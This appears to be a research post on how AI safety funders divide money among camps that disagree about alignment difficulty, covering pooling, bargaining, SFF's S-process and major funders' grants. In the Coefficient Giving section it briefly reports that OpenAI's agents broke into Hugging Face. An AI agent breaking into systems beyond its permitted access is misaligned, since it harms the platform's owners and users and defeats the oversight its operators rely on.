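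Outside funders are harder to coordinate. If a foundation pays for the easy-world programme, AI companies may spend less on the same work (crowding out), or a government may respond by spending more. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation divides donations between causes, describes both effects as difficult to model because nobody knows what the other funder would otherwise have done. According to the paper, crowding out is likely to matter more in fields with a lot of money, where several funders might pay for any given project.

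### What is it worth to learn which camp is right?

A funder who learned which camp was right before spending any money could give that camp the whole budget. Under the rule of thumb, with equal good possible in all three ranges, this would raise the expected good by 21%. The funder could then achieve with $54 million what it now expects from $100 million. It should therefore be willing to spend up to $46 million on finding out which camp is right, if it could be sure of getting the answer and the delay did no harm.

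Real studies are less conclusive. If a study had an 80% chance of supporting the right camp, the funder would move from 50/50 to 80/20 in favour of whichever camp it supported. The expected gain falls to 7%, which is worth up to $20 million. Both figures are for learning which camp's distribution is correct, assuming one of them is. Learning the exact difficulty of alignment would be worth more but is probably harder.

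With fixed budgets, the funder loses most of this value. If a study shows that camp B is right and camp A still controls $50 million, the result helps only if camp A accepts it. Neither camp has much reason to pay for the study, because each already thinks it knows the answer. A funder who uses separate budgets should therefore keep some money for studies that could show which camp is right, and say in advance how the results would change the budgets.

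### How the Cross-Cause Fund mixes its methods

Rethink Priorities has built a model that treats the choice between pooling and separate budgets as uncertain. In May 2026 it launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which distributes donations among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, including AI. Rethink Priorities reports that the first round of grants totaled more than $700,000, which is still small compared with the $200 million budget used in the model.

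The model scores every fund under a set of worldviews, each of which includes moral weights for people and animals, a view of the far future, and an attitude to risk. In a reply to a question about the launch, Rethink Priorities said that 14 worldviews influence its recommended split. Each has a credence, the organisation's degree of belief in it. The model then combines the scores using six methods, including Nash bargaining and maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Each method allocates the whole budget, and the final split is an average of the six allocations, weighted by how much Rethink Priorities trusts each method.

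Maximizing expected choiceworthiness means scoring each option under every moral view, averaging the scores weighted by credence, and choosing the option with the highest average. It handles uncertainty about morality the way expected value handles uncertainty about facts. Another method divides the budget among worldviews in proportion to the credence in each, then spends each share on the options that rank highest under that worldview.

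Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* compares these two methods for a donor with $10 million. The donor has 20% credence in a risk-neutral view, which weights every possible outcome by its probability, and 80% in a sceptical view, which discounts the most optimistic outcomes. The sceptical view counts outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile in full, gives those at the 99th percentile 1% of their normal weight, and ignores those beyond the 99.9th. Both views value people, animals and future years in the same way, so the example concerns attitudes to risk rather than beliefs about alignment.

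| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Sceptical score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (preventing biological catastrophes) | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

Credence-weighted budgets send $8 million to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness sends all $10 million to Sentinel Bio, which ranks first under the risk-neutral view, the one with 20% credence. Its average score is 0.2 × 1.12 × 10^31 minus 0.8 × 5.18 × 10^29, or about 1.8 × 10^30, while GiveWell's is about 20,000. Sentinel Bio's score is so large because preventing human extinction would allow an enormous number of future lives. On these figures, Sentinel Bio would get everything as long as credence in the risk-neutral view was above about 4.4%. Below that, its average score would be negative and GiveWell would get everything.

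Camps A and B have the same values, so for them maximizing expected choiceworthiness is the same as maximizing expected value under the linear pool. This can produce such an extreme result only if money does vastly more good in one camp's world than in the other's. The example in which money does a tenth as much good in hard worlds is a mild version of the same effect.

Averaging the methods' allocations is a reasonable hedge when returns diminish. A funder who couldn't decide between the linear pool's 78/19/3 split and the 46/40/14 split from separate budgets might average them to get 62/29/9. Judged by the pooled beliefs, this loses only 1.5% of the expected good, compared with 5% for separate budgets alone. But the methods have to suit the problem. Rethink Priorities uses bargaining because the worldviews it considers may have no common measure of value. A funder whose camps differ only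 about facts has less reason to give bargaining much weight.

### Deals between budget holders

Camps with separate budgets can do better by making deals than by spending alone. One such deal is a compromise, where both pay for a project that is neither camp's favourite. With constant returns and equal budgets, both camps will accept a compromise only if each considers the shared project at least half as good as its own favourite, because the shared project gets twice as much money as either camp could spend alone. The middle programme fails this test because each camp gives it a 16% chance of paying off, compared with 84% for its own favourite.

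With diminishing returns, a smaller compromise is possible: both camps would do better than the free-riding outcome of 48/4/48 if each moved some money to the middle programme. Because the camps mirror each other, any split that gives the outer programmes equal amounts has the same expected value under camp A's beliefs, camp B's beliefs and the linear pool. The best such split is 45/11/45, so a fair bargain between the camps would reproduce the pooled allocation.

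In a trade, each camp gives up something that the other dislikes. Camp B might object to grants that improve human feedback because that work can hide an AI's faults. Camp A might object to grants for a pause in AI development. If each camp thought the other's grants did enough harm, both could agree to drop their own and fund their second choices. In a milder version, each camp keeps its grants but pays for something to offset the harm.

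Loans suit camps that need money at different times. Camp B might want to assemble a team of theorists now, because the work could take decades, while camp A could wait for the next generation of AI models to test. Camp A would lend part of this year's budget and get more back later. But camp B may have equally urgent needs when the loan falls due. Camp A may also lose influence if the theorists do well and the funder decides to trust camp B more. And a camp that expects an AI catastrophe may borrow too readily, since it will have to repay mainly if it turns out to be wrong.

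Disagreement about facts makes wagers especially attractive. Suppose each camp is 90% sure that a study due next year will support its own view, and they agree that the loser will give the winner $10 million. Each expects to gain $8 million on average, but the total stays at $100 million, so they can't both be right. Camps with the same beliefs but different values couldn't both expect to gain money from such a bet. They might still bet as insurance, or to get more money in situations where they could use it especially well.

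Whether a wager helps the funder depends on its subject. If the study revealed which camp was right and the loser handed over its whole budget, the funder would get the full gain of about a fifth. The loser should also be glad to pay, because both camps want to reduce the same risk and the other camp could now do more good with the money. If the camps instead bet their whole budgets on something unrelated to alignment difficulty, such as an election, one camp would end up with everything, and a funder with no view on the election would think each camp equally likely to win. That bet would lower the expected good by 31%, even though both camps wanted it. The funder should therefore allow large wagers only on questions whose answers would change its own view of the camps.

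Someone also has to enforce these deals. A foundation that holds all the money can do this by adjusting next year's budgets. Independent donors would have to trust each other, or sign contracts that depend on questions that are hard to settle, such as whether alignment turned out to be easy.

### Bargaining as a defence of proportional splits

Kaczmarek and colleagues use imaginary deals of this kind to defend splitting donations in proportion to one's confidence in different moral theories. In their "moral marketplace", representatives of the theories bargain using Nash's formula. If no deal would benefit both sides, each spends its own share on its favourite option, so the donations are split proportionally.

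Nash proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions: rescaling one side's values doesn't change the result, no alternative is better for one side without being worse for another, bargainers in identical positions do equally well, and removing an option that nobody would have chosen makes no difference. To show why rescaling shouldn't matter, Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who is almost certain that malaria charities are best but can't quite rule out a religion on which another charity saves souls from hell. Under expected choiceworthiness, a soul could be worth so much that the second charity gets everything, whereas in the marketplace the religion's representative controls only a tiny share of the budget.

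The result depends on what happens if the representatives fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that the bargaining is only a metaphor, so no fact about the world settles what would happen. One of their suggestions is a lottery in which each theory's chance of controlling everything equals the person's credence in it. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, shows that such a lottery puts cautious theories at a disadvantage. Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health, and a share h of the money is worth √h according to that theory. A 60% chance of all the money is then worth the same as a guaranteed 36%, because √0.36 is 0.6. The theory's representative would accept anything above 36%, and will probably end up with less than 60%. If each theory instead owns its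 share from the start, the health theory can keep its 60%.

Critics may say that this assumes the conclusion, since a rule that starts from proportional ownership will tend to produce proportional splits. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that ownership gives a principled reason for the default and explains when to depart from it. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, but in the version of their paper published in 2024, they considered the question open.

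It is also hard to decide which choices to bargain over together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who is equally torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. Her utilitarian side cares much more about the money, and her common-sense side about not killing. If they bargain over both choices at once, each side gets what it cares about most, so Jenny lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk. If they bargain over each choice separately, neither side has anything to trade, and a coin toss decides each one.

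Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that people should bargain over whatever plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both matters together, so she should. This reply suits a foundation that can set several years' budgets at once, which would also let it make the exchange between years that Sempere recommends. It helps less with choices that nobody foresees.

Bargaining also works less well when the money can't be divided. One proposal is to hold a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding matches the person's credence in it, and to let the theories' representatives make deals before the draw. Someone with 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others would then have a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". An alternative is to choose whichever option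 is most likely to win the lottery. A funder with one large, indivisible grant would then always follow the camp with more weight, unless the two camps agreed on a deal.

An imaginary representative of a theory may also oppose research that could reduce its share. Similarly, the staff who run a camp's budget might resist a study that could lead the funder to eliminate that budget, even if they sincerely want to reduce risk. The funder would then lose some of the value of learning which camp is right.

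These difficulties might be worth accepting if the camps had different values. Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that a person torn between moral theories should look for a good compromise, whereas a person unsure about facts should look for a good gamble. A compromise protects each side from a result that is bad by its own standards, but it can prevent a funder from doing what it expects to reduce risk most. When money does a tenth as much good in hard worlds, the linear pool's 78/19/3 split achieves more on average than separate budgets. But by camp B's beliefs it achieves 25% less, so camp B would refuse any deal that produced this split. A funder has a reason to respect that refusal if camp B represents a moral view that might be true. If camp B is only making a prediction, the funder has already counted the chance that it is right.

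Lloyd defends proportional splits between moral theories but thinks that splitting in response to uncertainty about facts looks more like a bias. People saving for retirement often divide their money equally among whatever funds their provider offers. Those offered four bond funds and one stock fund tend to put four fifths into bonds, and similar people offered the reverse tend to put four fifths into stocks. A funder that gives every camp an equal budget could do the same thing. If it decided that camp B was really three camps, the share of money controlled by people who expect alignment to be hard would rise from half to three quarters, without any new evidence about alignment.

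## How do AI safety funders divide money when their advisers disagree?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money for the investor Jaan Tallinn, lets each of its advisers direct part of the budget and allocates a smaller part using an average of their views. Regranting programmes give individuals money to spend as they choose, while some committees average their members' scores. These methods handle all kinds of disagreement, not just about alignment difficulty, but each resembles either a linear pool or separate budgets.

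### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Its advisers, known as recommenders, study the applications and draw a curve for each one, showing how much good each further dollar would do. They adjust these curves as they discuss the applications with each other, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The funder draws a similar curve for each recommender, showing how valuable it would be to let that person direct each further dollar.

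Software then calculates the grants. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has taken part in four SFF rounds, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that recommenders take turns giving money to whatever they value most at that point. Once one recommender has funded an applicant, all the others place less value on giving it more, so they move on to something else.

The funder decides last. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oliver Habryka, who helped build the software, told Chen that funders can see which grants another million dollars would fund before deciding whether to give it. They can also check whether a recommender has ranked a strong applicant low in the hope that others will fund it.

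The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its S-Process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that every recommender likes, according to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. Suppose three recommenders direct $1 million each. Each has a different favourite project, which they rate at 6 units of good and the other two rate at 0. All three rate a fourth project at 4. Each of the four projects could use $1 million. Each recommender funds their favourite, and the fourth project gets nothing. A committee that ranked projects by average rating would fund the fourth project first, because its average is 4 and each favourite's is 2.

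Separate budgets create a free-riding problem. By their own ratings, all three recommenders would do better if they shared the cost of the fourth project. If the good done is proportional to the money, each would get 8 units, 4 from the shared project and 4 from funding two thirds of their favourite, instead of the 6 they would get from funding their favourite in full.

Rewarding excitement helps unusual projects that only one adviser understands, but one adviser's mistake can then be enough to fund a bad project. If each of twelve advisers had an independent 5% chance of badly overrating a harmful project, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of them did.

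### An averaged adviser beside the real ones

SFF also uses a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated adviser whose curves are an average of everyone else's, with equal influence for each person. In the example above, it would fund the fourth project first.

If the recommenders share values and their curves show expected payoffs, this simulated adviser makes the same choices as a funder using a linear pool, because both average the recommenders' expected payoffs.

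Letting the averaged adviser direct even a small share of the money can change the split considerably. Suppose one recommender holds camp A's beliefs and another camp B's, ten times the money does twice the good, and money can do equal good in all three ranges of difficulty. If the two recommenders direct $50 million each, taking turns leads to the free-riding split of 48/4/48 between the easy-world, middle and hard-world programmes. If they direct $45 million each and the averaged adviser directs $10 million, the split is 45/10/45, almost exactly the linear pool's 45/11/45. The averaged adviser spends its whole share on the middle programme because the camps have already funded the other two.

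In SFF's real rounds, the curves combine beliefs about alignment with other judgments. A recommender may rate a project low because alignment seems easy, because the team seems weak or because another funder is likely to pay. Mowshowitz complains that a single value per dollar has to reflect many conflicting considerations, and sees no way to avoid this without making the process even more complex.

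### The 2025 round

In 2025, twelve recommenders worked in three tracks. The Freedom Track was for projects that help AI strengthen people's freedom and prevent concentrations of authority, the Fairness Track was for projects that use AI to empower the disempowered, and the Main Track was broader.

| Source of recommendations | Recommenders | Planned | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
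| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Averaged adviser | simulated | no separate estimate | $3.58 million |

The total was $34.33 million, including about $9.7 million that recipients would get only if other donors gave too. The Main Track recommenders included Malo Bourgon, Nathan Labenz, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár and Irene Solaiman were in the Fairness Track, and Nell Watson and Mowshowitz were in the Freedom Track. Three other recommenders stayed anonymous.

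The Freedom Track directed at least three times its planned budget, while the Fairness Track fell short of its minimum. That came to about $4.7 million per person in the Freedom Track and $0.6 million in the Fairness Track. An equal split between camps would not allow such a difference, but a funder who trusts some advisers more, or thinks their projects are better, might want it. SFF does not explain how much either reason contributed.

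The tracks are also a poor guide to what kind of work the money supported. The Survival and Flourishing Fund notes that recommenders often crossed track boundaries. Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million, a small fraction of what the Freedom Track's recommenders gave out.

Some grants reflect strong support from a few people and others broader support. Of the 88 recommendations SFF lists, 30 got all their money from a single track.

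| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Averaged adviser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureBio | $754,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $754,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |

MIRI, an institute known for its pessimism about alignment, got 97% of its money from the Freedom Track. FAR AI got 74% of its money from the averaged adviser, probably because many recommenders thought it fairly good but few ranked it first. The averaged adviser gave MIRI nothing, which is harder to interpret. The average opinion of MIRI may have been low, or the Freedom Track may have already given it as much as the average opinion would support.

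For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million. It kept its three tracks, with six recommenders in the Main Track and three in each of the others, and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The fund separates these tracks and rounds by cause or values, not by people's views on how hard alignment is.

### Too many applications

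Recommenders are supposed to spend 30 hours on a round. Mowshowitz reports that more than 200 applications remained in 2026 after an initial filter, which leaves about nine minutes for each, including discussions. Mowshowitz has consistently spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. Recommenders had to deal with every application several times, and the process "was clearly breaking down", according to Mowshowitz, who still views it positively overall and thinks better software could save a lot of time.

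Habryka thinks recommenders should specialise instead of reading everything. That would save time, but it could make the averaged adviser less useful. If only two recommenders have studied a project, the others' low or missing ratings are weak evidence about its merit, and averaging them in would count ignorance as disapproval.

The organisers can also influence the results before any recommender votes. To be sure of consideration, an applicant must first get a speculation grant, an advance that any one of a group of trusted individuals can approve. Habryka told Chen that SFF had blocked these advances to all advocacy organisations, affecting about 25 groups and delaying $3 million to $10 million. Habryka was planning a rival platform at the time and mentioned the block partly to explain why. If people who expect alignment to be hard are more likely to support advocacy for a pause in AI development,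 a rule like this would reduce their influence without changing anyone's weight.

Habryka has since launched that platform. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a version of the S-process that is open to many funders, runs every three months and doesn't require evaluators to read every application. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one is willing to give the project up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the rest. In the example with camps A and B, this rule would split the cost of the middle programme fairly between the camps, but the programme would still get only about $4 million, because each camp would stop funding it once it valued its favourite more.

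Nobody on the platform can veto another funder's grant. A veto would make the platform work more like a geometric pool, in which the pooled probability of an outcome is zero if any one expert assigns it zero.

### Committees and regranting

Averaging scores is closest to a linear pool when the scores measure expected payoffs. Suppose a committee has equal numbers of members from camps A and B, and each member scores every programme from 0 to 10 by its chance of paying off. The easy-world and hard-world programmes each average 4.2, and the middle programme averages 1.6. The linear pool gives the same ranking.

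The committee's decisions stop resembling the linear pool's if it funds only what scores above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 5, it would fund none of the three programmes, although each camp gives one of them 8.4. A funder using the linear pool would divide the money among them. A limited scale also hides how strongly people feel. Someone who thinks a project is 1,000 times as good as the usual grant can give it only a 10, and one sceptic's 0 would bring the average down to 5.

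Regranting is the closest match to separate budgets. A funder gives individuals money and lets them make grants without a group decision. Manifund, an open grantmaking platform that Austin Chen founded in 2023, works partly like this. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), Manifund made 234 grants worth $6 million in 2025, or about $26,000 each. SFF's grants that year averaged about $390,000. Small, fast grants suit people who know a researcher or a niche subject well. Funders usually choose regrantors for that knowledge, not to represent different views, so ten regrantors could all hold the same view of alignment difficulty.

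Some regranting budgets also depend on what other people think. On Habryka's platform, if a regrantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to that project goes back to the regrantor. Regrantors whose choices appeal to nobody else therefore run out of money unless a funder steps in. This check is useful when the later evaluators know more about how the project turned out. But in a dispute that evidence can't yet settle, it rewards regrantors for predicting the evaluators' opinions. A regrantor from camp B would have a reason to avoid theory grants if most evaluators belonged to camp A.

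A funder can also combine the methods. The Long-Term Future Fund planned to put about $2 million through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform where funders can share the cost of projects. A fund that joins can use its own procedure to decide which projects it prefers. If that procedure averages its members' views, the fund uses a linear pool internally, while each funder keeps its own budget.

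### Coefficient Giving's grants

Coefficient Giving is much larger than any of these. The table's estimates of AI safety giving come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which describes many of them as best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
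| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |

The Longview figure for 2026 assumes the second half will match the first, and some money may appear in two rows. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure covers 226 public grants. On these estimates, its share of the field's funding would fall from nearly three quarters to a little over half, even though its spending would more than double. A mistake in how Coefficient Giving weighs its advisers would therefore affect far more money than a mistake in SFF's software.

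Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research instead of open applications. It also invites founders to start AI safety organisations through *Project Tailwind*, its programme for unsolved problems "that no one owns". Coefficient Giving's published worldviews don't separate people who expect alignment to be easy from people who expect it to be hard. Outsiders can try to infer from its grants how much weight it gives each camp, but the same grants can fit several explanations.

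Its 2026 grant of $160 million to Resolution, for example, looks like a bet that alignment is hard, because Resolution's founders think humanity is not on track to align superintelligence in time. The grant equals 40% of all the public AI safety grants counted for 2025 and about 16% of the spending expected in 2026.

Coefficient Giving might have made this grant because a pooled distribution gave hard worlds a substantial probability, because a specialist with camp B's beliefs had a budget to spend, or because the founders impressed the staff. The founders' view is also partly about time. Someone could think alignment is only moderately hard and still expect people to run out of time because AI is advancing so quickly. A grant for that situation might pay for fast work on the middle programme instead of basic theory.

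To infer the weights properly, someone would have to sort every grant in the portfolio by the levels of alignment difficulty at which it would help, and account for what AI companies already spend at each level.

Another large grant would be hard to assign to just one of the three programmes. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other organisation to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An investigation like this could help in an easy world by revealing faults that ordinary training can fix, and in a hard world by giving governments evidence for stopping development.

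### Money that depends on AI companies

Much more money may be coming. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That figure covers every cause, so AI safety might get only a small part. Stan reports that the projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Anthropic had done so by late November.

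Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, are also heavily exposed to AI through their investments. If so, having several funders protects the field from a crash less than it seems to.

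If donations fell in proportion to the companies' value, a 10% chance of an 80% fall would reduce expected giving by only 8%. But the loss would come all at once, which is bad for theorists who need years of steady funding. A safety funder could prepare by selling some shares early or setting aside money for long projects.

Another of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might be tolerable because safety funding would be worth much less in that world. This makes sense if the companies lose value because AI progress stalls, but less so if alignment proves so hard that governments stop them from training new models. Money for basic theory could then disappear just as people had time to use it, so camp B has more reason than camp A to want reserves.

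New donors don't necessarily bring new opinions. Mowshowitz expects that, by default, much of the money will go to safe, familiar choices and to cautious regranting organisations that make correlated mistakes. Correlation greatly reduces the value of extra advisers. If n advisers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is r, their average is as accurate as that of

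n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

independent advisers. With a correlation of 0.5, ten advisers are worth only 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

Nobody has measured this correlation for AI safety donors. Employees of AI companies may have evidence that other donors lack, but they could also make the same errors as one another, because they work with the same systems and have a financial interest in the same companies.

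Lightcone Commons is a small example of a new institution relying on familiar people. Of the roughly $24 million tentatively planned for its first round, about $15 million was to come from Tallinn and Moskovitz. By November, it had decided its first grants. Habryka listed seven confirmed evaluators, including Soares, Mowshowitz and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares and Mowshowitz had both advised SFF in 2025, and Soares and Yudkowsky are both from MIRI. Funders can also bring their own evaluators, so a new donor who wanted independent judgement could recruit someone from outside this circle and have them review the evidence before hearing the others' ratings.
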